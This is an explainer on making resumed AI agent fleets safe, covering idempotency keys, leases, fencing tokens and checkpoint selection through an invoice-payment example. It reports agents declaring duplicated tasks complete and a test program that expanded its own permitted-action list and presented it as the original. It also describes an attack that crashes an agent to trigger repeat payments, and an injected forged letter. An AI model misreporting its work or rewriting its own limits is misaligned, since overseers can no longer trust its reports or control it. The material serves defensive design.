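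Even an agent that never crashed can't tell whether a service carried out a request that timed out. The timeout looks the same whether the service never received the request, carried it out but its reply was lost, or is about to carry it out. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, calls situations observation-equivalent if the agent sees the same thing in each.

The harness can follow one of two simple rules, and each gives a different guarantee:

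- **At-most-once:** the harness never resends. The supplier can't receive the money twice but may never receive it.
- **At-least-once:** the harness resends until it gets an answer. The supplier will receive the money but may receive it twice.

The company wants an exactly-once effect, meaning one payment no matter how many requests the harness has to send. Li counts a payment as duplicated even if the agent notices and refunds it, because the money moved twice.

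### The output commit problem

Part of the solution is the rule that a system may send something out only if it can later restore the state it was in at that moment. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem and credit it to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini. One of their examples is a cash machine, which can't take back the notes it has handed to a customer.

Logging the plan first ensures that the payer can recover its decision to pay, but it doesn't tell the payer whether the bank acted.

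The survey's model assumes that the outside world can't keep any state or take part in the recovery, which is true of a printer but not of a bank. A bank can record which requests it has already handled, and the standard way to avoid repeating an action depends on that record.

### The standard remedy

1. The harness creates an idempotency key for the payment, usually a long random string.
2. It writes the key and the complete request to the effect log, and waits until the entry is safely stored.
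3. It sends the request with the key.
4. It writes the bank's answer to the log before passing it to the model.
5. On resuming, it looks for entries without an answer. For each one, it either asks the bank about the payment or sends the stored request again with the same key.

Joshi likewise requires a harness to log an action before starting it. His own harness hands each entry to the operating system, so the entry survives if the harness crashes. Forcing the entry onto the disk takes longer but also protects it from a power cut, which is clearly worth the wait for payments. If the action's outcome is still unknown after a crash, Joshi allows the harness to warn the model or, more strictly, to block the conversation until a person has settled the matter.

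Li proves that resending a request with the same key makes the action happen exactly once, provided that the service carries out at most one request per key and answers repeats with the original outcome. The harness keeps sending the request until it gets an answer, so the action happens at least once. It can't happen twice, because every copy of the request has the same key, including any copy still on its way.

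Asking the bank whether a payment went through is less reliable. If the payer's request times out, the payer might check the list of payments, find nothing and send a new request without a key. But the first request may have been waiting in a queue and could still go through a minute later, resulting in two payments.

Li proves that no amount of checking fully solves this, because the payer can't tell a lost request from a delayed one until the delayed one goes through. If the payer resends after, say, ten minutes to make sure a lost payment gets made, it will also resend when the request is merely delayed for longer than that, and the supplier will be paid twice. Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay, but Li notes that few services document one.

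### How well models handle an unknown outcome

Li tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, e-mail and similar tasks, in 25,930 runs. The instructions usually told the agent to do everything exactly once. When the service had acted and only its answer was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%.

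Waiting before resending a request didn't prevent duplicates in these runs. In 123 of the runs with a delayed request, the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and all 123 produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents based their wait on the delay the service documented for its search results, which is unrelated to how long a request can stay in a queue.

Li then changed the services so that every action accepted a key, and reran four of the models. The agents usually attached a key without extra instruction, and duplicates of delayed requests fell from 61% to 9%. None of the 432 repeats that used the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came mainly from agents that had sent their first request without a key.

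The harness should therefore attach a key to the first attempt at every request. This also protects against a network that delivers one request twice. The agent sees no error in that case, so it has no reason to check for duplicates. The strongest models ended up with duplicates in 74% of such runs.

The harness's builder should also check for retries hidden in other software. Many libraries for calling a service automatically resend a request after a timeout. When Li simulated these retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

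An agent's own report is poor evidence of what happened. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the final state may also look correct after an extra irreversible action. Invoice 17 has the status "paid" whether it was paid once or twice, so somebody has to count the payments at the bank to find duplicates.

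### Long pauses and expired keys

Services keep keys for a limited time. In the older version of its API, the payment company Stripe can delete a key once it is 24 hours old, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. If the harness reuses a deleted key, Stripe treats the request as new. Stripe's *API v2 overview* gives 30 days for the newer version. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* gives 24 hours by default, and Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives 30 minutes.

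Suppose the payer sends its request at 4 p.m. on Friday, the fleet stops before the answer arrives, and the harness resends the request with the same key when the fleet resumes:

| Service | Resumes after 10 minutes | Resumes on Monday at 9 a.m. | Resumes after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargebee (30 minutes) | Safe | May repeat the action | May repeat the action |
| Checkout.com (24 hours) | Safe | May repeat the action | May repeat the action |
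| Stripe, older version (24 hours) | Safe | May repeat the action | May repeat the action |
| Stripe, newer version (30 days) | Safe | Safe | May repeat the action |

The 24-hour limit runs from the first request, not from the start of the pause. If an agent first requested a payment 23 hours before the fleet stopped, only one hour remains.

Checking whether an action went through is more reliable after a long pause, although keys are less so. Ten seconds after a timeout, the first request may still be in a queue, so the payment could still go through even if it isn't on the list of payments. By Monday, a request sent on Friday has almost certainly either gone through or failed, and the list should show which.

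The harness should therefore resend the request with the same key after a short pause. After a long one, it should first check for the payment and pay under a new key only if the payment is missing. The effect log should record the time of the first request and the service's time limit so that the harness can tell which case applies.

There can be a period when neither method is safe. In Li's tests, when every request took 90 seconds to go through, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When requests took between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84%. Li chose these delays for the tests, so they don't show how long real banks take. But if a service kept keys for only 30 minutes and could take two hours to act, the harness would have no safe way to resend between those two times.

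It is better to check during the pause whether open payments went through. A supervising program can do this while every agent stays halted, as long as it has its own read-only login to the bank account.

Repeating a request with an unexpired key doesn't always complete the payment. If the first request ended in a server error, the older version of Stripe's interface returns the same error to every repeat with that key. The harness then has to check whether a payment exists and, if not, use a new key. The newer version runs the failed request again when the harness repeats it with the same key.

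### Why agents write a different request

The remedy assumes that the resumed harness sends the request it stored. Many agent frameworks instead restore the conversation from a checkpoint and ask the model to continue. If the checkpoint was saved before the payment, the model writes the request again, possibly with a new reference.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) shows how somebody could exploit this. A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference and completes the transfer. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which crashes the agent with a malformed reply. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again with a different reference. The bank therefore treats the transfer as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. He can cause another crash to receive another $500, and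 each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

One test used the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. All ten runs restored from a checkpoint made the payment twice, while none of the ten runs without a restore did.

This is good evidence that restoring the agent caused the duplicates. It doesn't show how often they happen in practice, because the checkpoint in the test always came just before the payment. It also covers only one model and a few runs. If the true rate were 74%, ten duplicates out of ten would still occur about one time in 20. (The same paper shows that a restored agent can reuse an approval it has already spent, which is a question of whether saved permissions are still valid.)

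Zheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the unpredictability of language models. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's text even at the setting meant to remove randomness. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, doesn't guarantee that a remote model will produce the same output again.

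But an ordinary program would also pay twice if it generated a new random reference after being restored. A bigger cause of repeated payments is probably that the restored conversation no longer contains the old reference. In Li's tests, the agents kept their conversations, and when the first request had a key, they reused it in 432 of 434 repeats.

With a language model, the rest of the request can change too. The payer may describe the payment in different words, or deduct a discount that it overlooked the first time. A harness that calculates the key from the request can then get a different key. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) calculate the key from the agent's name, the type of action, the contents of the request and the approximate time. That works for a retry a few seconds later, when the harness still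 has the key. If the harness lost the key in a crash and calculated it again on Monday, the later time alone would change the key.

But without the time, two genuine $500 payments to the same supplier could have the same key, and the bank would ignore the second one.

The harness also shouldn't leave the choice of key to the model. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had to decide what to do after a timeout, given information that included the valid key and an extra one. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly all 40 times.

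Zheng and colleagues found at least 45 reported issues with repeated actions in 12 agent frameworks, including e-mails that CrewAI sent again, charges that n8n repeated after a retry, and tools that Claude Code ran a second time after a person had approved them. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

The count is only a rough guide. Most of the reports come from users, and popular frameworks attract more of them. Some reports concern other problems, such as one in Cursor where undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. Still, a LangGraph maintainer has confirmed that tools can run again when an agent resumes, and Google warns in the documentation for its agent toolkit that rewinding an agent doesn't undo its external effects.

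### Resending the stored request or comparing the new one

One solution is for the harness to finish the old request before it calls the model. It finds the payment in the effect log, sends the stored request with its original key, and gives the model the bank's answer as though it had arrived late. The model can't change the request because it doesn't write the request again. If the payment already has a recorded answer, the harness returns that instead, as in durable execution.

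To avoid repeating an action, the harness must reuse the tool results in the log as well as the model's replies. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that replayed recorded agent runs using the model's stored replies but ran the tools for real. In one replay, the system tried to connect to the machine named in the recording, even though the log held a response for that call. If an agent that makes payments were replayed this way, it would contact the bank again.

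The harness also needs a rule for calls that don't match anything in the log, as *Replayable Financial Agents* points out. For a payment, the safest rule is to stop and ask a person.

Resending the stored request is wrong if circumstances have changed. Somebody may have paid invoice 17 by hand over the weekend, or the operator may have returned to an earlier checkpoint so that the agent would make a different decision. Continuing from that earlier checkpoint creates a fork, which needs a record of the payment so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

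Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program between the agent and its tools that would log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and checking those that show the agent's intent, such as the recipient and the amount. If the new request means the same thing as a logged one, ACRFence would return the recorded answer. If they differ, it would block the new request, show the agent the earlier one, and require an explicit fork.

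This would work with any agent framework, and nobody would have to describe each tool in advance. But Zheng and colleagues tested only the attacks and had not implemented ACRFence. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request and that an attacker might deceive it.

In the invoice job, the same supplier might send two invoices for $500. If the second model treated the payment for invoice 18 as a repeat of the one for invoice 17, it would return the old receipt, and invoice 18 would go unpaid. The comparison can also show that two requests match, but if the first has no recorded answer, it can't show whether the bank carried it out.

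There is a simpler solution for invoices. Li suggests that the harness keep one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies. Here the harness could store one key per invoice number. It would then attach the original key to any new request for invoice 17, however the model words the request and even if another agent has taken over the invoice.

Stripe also compares a repeated request with the original and returns an error if the details differ. If the payer changed the amount from $500 to $490, it would get an error instead of making a second payment, at least until the key expired. The harness should fill in the payment's description itself, because even a harmless change of wording by the payer would cause the same error.

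This depends on the work having its own identifiers. A research agent that decides on its own to buy a market report has no invoice number to identify the purchase, and after a restore it may choose a slightly different report. A second model that compares requests could be more useful there, especially if it refers doubtful cases to a person.

### Services with no key and no way to check

Some services, such as one of Li's simulated social networks, accept no key and offer no way to look up earlier requests. When such a service had acted but returned an error or no answer, the strongest models usually asked a person, and they duplicated the action in 13% of runs. The rate was about 30% for actions that accepted no key but could be looked up, where the models trusted lookup results that were often out of date. The simulated person they asked always knew whether the action had gone through,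 but a real colleague might have no way to find out.

Sometimes a builder can change the action so that repeating it does no harm. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" twice has the same result as setting it once, while adding $500 to a running total twice makes the total $500 too high. Putting the invoice number in every payment and letter also helps, because the supplier can recognise and report duplicates.

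The problem remains if builders put their own program in front of the service to accept keys. That program can also crash after sending a request and restart with no record of whether the service acted.

The remaining choice is between resending and not resending, and it depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *q* be the probability that the first attempt succeeded, *D* the cost of a duplicate and *L* the cost of leaving the action undone. Resending has an expected cost of *qD*, and not resending has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L*. Suppose that *q* is 80% and that a person can find out what happened for $15 worth of time:

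| Action | *D* | *L* | Resend | Don't resend | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the supplier | $1 | $20 | **$0.80** | $4 | $15 |
| Payment of $500 | $500 | $100 | $400 | $20 | **$15** |

The figures are invented, and in practice *q* is a guess, but the two actions differ enough that a rough guess will do. The harness should resend the letter, and somebody should phone the bank about the payment. The builder can set this rule for each tool before the fleet starts.

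## How does a resumed fleet avoid doing the same task twice?

The remedies for repeated actions are for an agent that can't tell whether its own request went through. A resumed fleet can also contain two agents that each have invoice 17 on their list. If the harness attaches one idempotency key per invoice, the bank pays only once. But both agents still use tokens, the supplier may get two letters, and one agent may overwrite the other's entry in the status file. A task such as writing software may have no single request to attach a key to.

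### Claims, leases and heartbeats

Fleets often distribute work through a task queue, a stored list from which agents take their next job. An agent claims a task by marking it as taken. The claim has to be atomic, meaning that the agent checks that the task is free and marks it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two agents can find invoice 17 free and both take it. Simple tools are enough for this. In course slides from UT Austin, an agent claims a task by creating a folder. The command fails if the folder already exists, so only one agent can succeed.

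Agents that claim tasks by posting notes can still duplicate work, because a note doesn't stop an agent that hasn't read it from taking the same task. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents working on libexpat, a software library that reads XML files. Both submitted the same feature two minutes apart. One then posted a note claiming the next piece of work so that nobody would duplicate it, but the other hadn't checked the notes since and built the same thing. In 13 minutes they built two features twice, and the second versions added nothing to the best score. When an agent resumes, its information about other agents' claims is at least as old as the pause, so the harness should fetch the current claims before the agent continues.

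If an agent crashes while holding a claim, no other agent can take the task. The usual solution is a lease, which is a claim that expires unless the agent renews it. Agents renew their leases with heartbeats, short messages sent at regular intervals. The harness should send them, because a model can't send anything while it waits for a ten-minute command. But heartbeats then show only that the harness is running, so an agent that repeats the same steps without making progress keeps its task. A limit on the number of renewals prevents this.

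A short lease frees a crashed agent's tasks quickly, but it also expires during any interruption that lasts longer than the lease.

### A ten-minute pause on a 60-second lease

Suppose the company has added a second payer, and the first holds invoices 17 to 20 when the operator pauses the fleet for ten minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00:00 | The first payer renews its lease on invoices 17 to 20 for 60 seconds |
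| 2:00:20 | The operator pauses the fleet, and the heartbeats stop |
| 2:01:00 | The lease expires |
| 2:10:20 | The fleet resumes, and the coordinator gives the four invoices to the second payer |
| 2:10:25 | The second payer starts on invoice 17 |
| 2:10:25 | The first payer continues with invoice 17, which its saved conversation lists as its own |

A paused agent sends no heartbeats, so the coordinator treats it as crashed even though nothing has malfunctioned. A crash usually affects one agent's tasks, but a pause longer than the lease makes every claim in the fleet expire. If 1,000 agents each hold a task, the coordinator may reassign all 1,000.

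The first payer could check its lease before every payment. After a planned pause, this catches most cases because the harness can make the check before the agent does anything else. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains why the check isn't enough when a duplicate would do real damage. A program can freeze between the check and the action. A snapshot of a whole machine can cause this, since a restored program continues from its next instruction as though no time had passed. The request can also arrive late. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds, longer than the payer's whole lease.

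### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that rises with each new claim. The first payer's claim on invoices 17 to 20 has the number 33, and the second payer's has 34. Each payer includes its number in every request. The service records the highest number it has received for each invoice and rejects any request with a lower one. Once it has received 34 for invoice 17, it rejects the first payer's request, however late that request arrives. This method doesn't depend on accurate clocks. The data-storage company Hazelcast builds such tokens into one of its locks.

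Tokens only help if the service checks them. If the bank ignores the token number, it accepts both payments. The company can put its own gateway in front of the bank to refuse outdated numbers. The gateway must then be the only program with the bank login, and it still can't recall a request it has already forwarded.

An invoice can still be paid twice if the first payer's request arrives before the second payer has sent anything. The service accepts the first request because 33 is still the highest number it has received, and then accepts the second because 34 is higher. To avoid this, the second payer should register its number with the service before doing anything else, and then look up which invoices the first payer has already paid. Any request from the first payer will then either have gone through before the registration, and appear in the lookup, or be refused.

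The counter must never go backward. If the operator restores the coordinator from a checkpoint saved before it issued 34, it will issue 34 again to another agent, and the service can't distinguish the two claims. The counter should therefore be stored with the effect log, where a rollback can't change it. Kleppmann warns that keeping the counter on a single server isn't safe either, because that server may fail. He recommends a system such as ZooKeeper, which keeps agreed copies on several machines.

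Kleppmann's article mainly criticizes Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database that produces no such numbers. Redlock's designer, antirez (2016), published a reply. Kleppmann conceded that the reply made some good points but kept his conclusions.

### Pausing the lease clock or reissuing the claims

The coordinator can avoid reassigning tasks by stopping the lease clock during the pause. It records that the first payer has 40 seconds left and, on resuming, sets the lease to expire 40 seconds later. Every agent keeps its tasks and what it has learned about them. But this doesn't work for crashes, because the coordinator has to be notified of the pause in advance. If an outside service runs the queue, the operator probably can't stop its clock, so a supervising program would have to keep renewing the leases. Stopping the clock is also a poor choice when only some agents stop for several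 days, because the others can't take over their urgent invoices.

Alternatively, the coordinator can cancel every claim when it restarts and give out the unfinished tasks again under new numbers. This works after a crash as well as a pause. But an agent that takes over a half-finished task must find out what its predecessor did. The predecessor's conversation also still shows the task as assigned to that agent, so the harness must correct the conversation before the model acts.

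For a planned pause, it is probably best to reissue each claim to the same agent under a new number. The first payer gets invoices 17 to 20 back with the number 34. If one of its requests has been stuck in the network since before the pause, the gateway refuses it because it has the old number, 33. The harness can resend that request with the new number and the original idempotency key. The gateway should remove the number before forwarding the request so the repeat still matches the original. If the first payer doesn't come back, its new lease expires and the coordinator gives the invoices to the second payer with the number 35.

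A coordinator that has lost its list of claims could wait until the longest possible lease has run out before handing out any tasks. Redlock's documentation recommends a similar delay for servers that restart after a crash. Kleppmann objects that this depends on an accurate clock. The delay also doesn't protect against an agent that was paused during the wait and resumes as if its lease were still valid.

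### Repeated delegation, double resumes and lost reports

Tasks can also be duplicated without any lease expiring. Suppose the coordinator crashes after giving invoice 18 to the checker, and the operator restores it from a checkpoint saved just before the handoff. The coordinator will delegate the invoice again while the checker is still working on it. Delegation is an external effect for the coordinator, so the harness should log it beforehand and give the task a fixed identifier, such as "check invoice 18", that lets the queue reject a second copy.

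Identifiers work only if the coordinator divides the work the same way each time. A coordinator that runs on a language model may split the invoices by number the first time and by supplier the second. The new tasks would overlap with the old ones, but none of the identifiers would match. The harness should therefore restore the list of tasks instead of asking the model to plan again.

Two processes may also resume the same checkpoint, for example if a person presses Resume just as an automatic restart begins. Schneider reports in *Still Not Durable* that Microsoft's Agent Framework had no lock, lease or fencing token to prevent this. He found no protection in Strands Agents either. Schneider co-founded Diagrid, which sells a rival approach. He wrote before the Agent Framework's general release, which Microsoft planned for March 2026, so the framework may have changed since.

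If two processes resume the same run, they duplicate the whole fleet. Each copy is consistent on its own, and both copies of the first payer have the number 33, so the bank's gateway accepts requests from either. The run itself therefore needs a claim. Before resuming the run, a process could change its number in the checkpoint store from 1 to 2, but only if it is still 1. The second process would find a 2 and stop. The first process would then reissue every task claim under a new number. Anyone who wants a second continuation should create a fork with its own identifier.

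An agent may also do work without reporting it. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a run in which the coding agent Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. The main agent divided 22 of the tool's commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to report. At the deadline, two had reported and the other 18 were still running, but five of those 18 had already written source files to the shared workspace.

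A coordinator that resumed this job from the reports alone would assign all 18 pieces of work again. It should first look in the workspace and test any files it finds, since their authors may not have finished them. For payments, the effect log records what the payer did, even if the payer's message to the coordinator was lost.

### When agents share data

Two agents on the same task are likely to change the same data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, by Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, measures how often an agent saves a result based on data that another agent has since changed.

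Khan ran 100 sessions of each of three small jobs with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Job | Sessions with the fault |
|---|---|
| An editor and a reviewer work on one document | 100% |
| A planner writes a plan, and then an executor carries it out | 1% |
| Three agents report, prioritise and resolve a support ticket | 35% |

These rates don't show how common the fault is in real use, because the first job made it unavoidable and the second nearly ruled it out. Khan also ran six scenarios modelled on published templates for agent frameworks, 100 times each. The fault occurred in 90 of the 600 sessions, all 90 in the one scenario where agents shared an editable workspace. It didn't occur in any of 600 recorded runs from existing frameworks, though Khan's software could convert only half of the collection those runs came from.

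The risk seems to depend mostly on whether agents edit shared data at the same time. None of these tests included a pause. A pause would probably raise the risk by lengthening the time between when an agent reads data and when it saves its changes.

Outdated information only sometimes changes the outcome. When Khan gave the model the newer value and asked again, the reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the ticket engineer's in 18 of 33. The editor's decision didn't change in any of 100 cases, because its writing didn't depend on what it had read.

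Shared data can also disappear. Khan asked four agents in Letta, a system that gives agents shared memory, to add a step to the same plan at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions vanished without an error message. If agents recorded their task claims in such a plan, each lost entry would make a claimed task look free.

Khan compared two ways to prevent outdated saves. Locking the data before an agent reads it eliminated the fault in all three jobs. Checking for changed data at the moment of saving eliminated it in two jobs, but it remained in 3% of the ticket sessions. Locking raised the cost of a ticket session to 1.6 times the original with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but added little in the other two jobs. Checking added about 8% in one job and no clearly measurable cost in the others.

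These costs leave out the work the agents lost. In the job with the editor and the reviewer, both methods discarded the reviewer's changes in every session. A fleet that uses either method also needs a rule for retrying refused work.

### Task claims in coding fleets

Two accounts from early 2026 describe how fleets of coding agents claimed tasks. Both come from companies that sell coding agents, and neither gives the number of tasks that were done twice.

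Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how agents at Cursor first coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same task. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it. Some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without holding it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three.

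Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. In the next design, planner agents created tasks and worker agents completed them without coordinating with one another. Lin reports that hundreds of workers could then add to one codebase with few conflicts.

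In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents at Anthropic that claimed tasks by adding text files to a folder called `current_tasks`, which they shared through git. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git forced the second to choose another. An agent deleted its file after finishing the task and merging its changes with the other agents' work.

Carlini mentions no expiry for these claims. One agent accidentally killed its own process and ended the loop that kept it running. If it held a claim at the time, the claim file would have stayed until somebody deleted it.

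The claims also stopped helping when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel. Claims can prevent duplicate work only if the tasks really are different, and here every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by having each agent's test compile most of the kernel's files with an established compiler and use the new compiler only on a random selection of the rest, so the agents found different bugs.

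Assigning tasks centrally also worked better in a controlled comparison. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 small programming tasks. When tasks were assigned in advance, the median speed was 1.36 times that of a single agent. When agents chose their own tasks and coordinated by message, it was 0.88 times, slower than one agent alone. These teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with preassigned tasks, partly because agents edited the same files at the same time or overwrote each other's finished work.

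Choosing their own tasks helped the agents cover for slow ones. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 1.4 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when each task had a fixed owner.

### When to accept duplicates

Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent damage. If the first kind fails, somebody pays a few cents more or gets the same email twice, but if the second kind fails, the result may be a corrupted file or the wrong dose of a drug.

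When duplicated work would only waste effort, strict claims can delay a job more than the duplicates they prevent would. A job that 20 agents could finish in one day without waiting or overlapping would take seven to ten days at the speed of Cursor's locked file. It would take two days if the agents used no claims and half of their work was duplicated.

Duplication is sometimes useful. Mieczkowski and colleagues point to MapReduce, a method for processing large amounts of data on many machines, which gives slow tasks to several workers and accepts whichever result arrives first. Similarly, if the agent assigned to a research task hasn't come back, a resumed fleet could start a second agent without waiting for the lease to expire, and discard the later answer.

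Merging two results is harder than discarding one. The agents in Anthropic's fleet merged their own changes, although conflicts were frequent. But a merge can succeed and still leave two versions of the same function in the program. Carlini had one of the agents find and combine duplicate code.

In the invoice job, payments need strict claims with fencing tokens and an idempotency key for each invoice. Checking an invoice changes nothing outside the fleet, so a loose claim is enough. If two checkers examine invoice 18 and agree, the company wastes a few cents. If one approves it and the other rejects it, the coordinator should ask a person before the payer sends any money.

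## When is saved work still fit to continue?

A fleet can resume from checkpoints that are consistent with each other, with a complete effect log and valid task claims, and still do the wrong thing. A checkpoint records the information the agents had when the harness saved it. If some of that information is no longer true, or never was, an accurate restore brings the error back too.

### Three days later

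Suppose the invoice fleet stops on Friday afternoon, when the payer has the approval for invoice 17 but hasn't sent the $500. No call is outstanding and no message is missing. On Monday, any of the following would make the saved state unfit to continue from:

| Saved on Friday | What the operator knows on Monday | If the fleet simply continues |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's bank account | The supplier changed its bank details on Saturday | The payer sends the money to the old account |
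| An instruction to approve correct invoices of up to $1,000 | The finance manager has lowered the limit to $250 | The checker approves invoices that a person should see |
| 30 approvals based on a price list | The list was last year's | The payer pays 30 invoices that nobody has properly checked |
| A forged letter that the payer had obeyed, which led to the halt | The letter is still in the payer's conversation | The payer may obey it again |

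The first two problems arose during the pause and make every checkpoint out of date. Going back to an older checkpoint doesn't help, because the agents need new information. The other two were already in the saved state on Friday. They affect only the checkpoints saved after the error got in, so an older one may be sound.

For the changed bank details, the harness should look up the account again in the company's supplier records, because the payer's conversation contains only the old account number. Fraudsters also send false notices of new bank details, so a person should confirm the change by calling a phone number the company already had.

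### Which work has to be redone

The new bank account affects very little of Friday's work, so the operator doesn't need to discard everything and start over. The checker compared invoice 17 with the order and the delivery note, and that comparison didn't depend on the account number. The approval is still valid, and only the payment needs new details.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *REVISE*, describe software that makes this distinction when a user changes the instructions while agents are working. It records what data each task read, which earlier tasks it built on and which decisions led to it. After a change, it finds the tasks that read the changed data, along with everything that depends on them, and treats each task according to its progress:

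| Task | Affected by the change | Not affected |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | Run it again | Reuse the result |
| Running | Cancel it, and run it again if still needed | Let it continue |
| Not started | Hold it back until it can use the new data | Start it as planned |

REVISE checks again just before a result takes effect, because a task may have read outdated data after the first check. If its records are incomplete, it redoes more of the work, or all of it if necessary.

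In tests with Qwen3-14B, a small language model, this method used 41% to 56% fewer model calls than starting over, and 31% to 44% fewer than redoing everything from the first affected step. All 15,939 test runs matched the result of a full restart with the latest data. Qi and colleagues didn't test recovery from crashes. The same sorting should work after a planned pause, when no task is still running, but that is an inference.

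Work based on a false premise needs similar treatment. In *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026), withdrawing a premise deactivates every conclusion that rests on it, directly or indirectly. A conclusion returns only if the system can derive it again without that premise. For the old price list, this means deactivating all 30 approvals and having the checker repeat them with the current list. Most may be right, but nobody can tell which beforehand.

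Both methods need a record of what depends on what, which is hard to get from a language model. The harness can log that the checker opened the price list, but not whether the list influenced a particular decision. The cautious assumption is that the list may have influenced everything the checker wrote afterwards in the same conversation.

### Choosing a checkpoint

When an error got in before the halt, somebody has to decide how far back to go. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, propose a rule for this. Let *B* be the set of saved checkpoints. Restoring the latest one means choosing the newest member of *B*. Under their rule, the system considers only the smaller set

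{*b* ∈ *B* : current evidence supports continuing from *b*}.

The evidence can include test results, approvals and how recent both are. The system must also find an action that is allowed from the chosen checkpoint, such as retrying the failed step or making a new plan. For example, a payment with an unknown outcome can rule out a retry even if the checkpoint is sound. If no qualifying checkpoint has an allowed action, the system must not continue automatically.

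In one example, an agent saves an approved document as checkpoint A and then an experimental edit as checkpoint B. The edit fails a required check, and later a tool call fails. Restoring the latest checkpoint would bring back the failed edit, but the rule selects A, provided its approval still applies.

Zhang and Liu compared the two methods in scripted tasks and in tasks with real files:

| Test | Restoring the latest: right checkpoint | Zhang and Liu's rule: right checkpoint | Final result passed |
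|---|---|---|---|
| 12 scripted cases, newest checkpoint fit | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 with the latest, 12 with the rule |
| 4 scripted cases, newest checkpoint unfit | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | All, with both methods |
| 20 file cases, newest checkpoint unfit | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | All, with both methods |

In the file cases, a model rewrote an approved document and left out something required, such as a heading or a citation. The system saved this faulty version as the newest checkpoint. After a simulated timeout, each method restored its chosen version, and a separate model call repaired the file.

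Zhang and Liu built these cases so that the newest checkpoint was always unfit, and a method that always restores it had to fail. The scores of 0 and 20 therefore don't measure how often the newest checkpoint is unfit in practice. All 40 final files passed, so checking the finished work didn't reveal which runs had started from a rejected version. Starting from a bad checkpoint is riskier for an agent that makes payments than for one that writes documents, because a document can be repaired before anyone uses it, but the money may be sent before anyone notices.

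Going back further than necessary repeats completed work. In scripted tasks that failed at the last of eight steps, starting over took 16 step attempts in total, while restoring the last good checkpoint took nine.

The file tests relied on judgments made when each checkpoint was saved. A separate experiment tested whether a system would reconsider those judgments when a failure occurred. It used 18 cases, divided equally among three groups. In the first group, the system had to continue. In the second, the evidence had expired, and in the third, an external action with an unknown outcome ruled out every way of continuing. The system ran each case twice and decided correctly all 36 times, continuing in 12 runs and stopping in 24.

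Zhang and Liu supplied the rules and facts for all these tests. For the invoice fleet, somebody would still have to decide how long a supplier's bank details count as current.

The tests also showed that the program being checked shouldn't supply the rules for the check. In one test, a replacement program expanded the list of permitted actions and presented it as the original. The run passed a check against that list but failed a check against a copy saved before the program started. By the time the second check rejected the run, the forbidden action had already taken place.

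### When others have already used the result

Returning one agent to a sound checkpoint can still be wrong if other agents have acted on what it did after that checkpoint. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. One subtask reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and another picks a time and sends the invitations. If the calendar data then turns out to be outdated, the framework can roll back the first subtask and run it again, but the invitations have already been sent, and the new list of times may not include the one they name.

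DART, the software they built, tests whether a rollback is admissible before carrying it out. It must be able to identify exactly which subtask failed and find a checkpoint belonging to that subtask. It then rejects any checkpoint if going back would

- undo output that another subtask has already used in work that is now final, or
- cross an external action that the rules don't allow a rollback to cross.

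DART restores the newest checkpoint that passes. If none does, it blocks the rollback and reruns the whole task.

In 47 attempted recoveries, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, seven because of external actions and five because of dependent work. The developers audited these decisions and found no unsafe rollbacks or unnecessary blocks.

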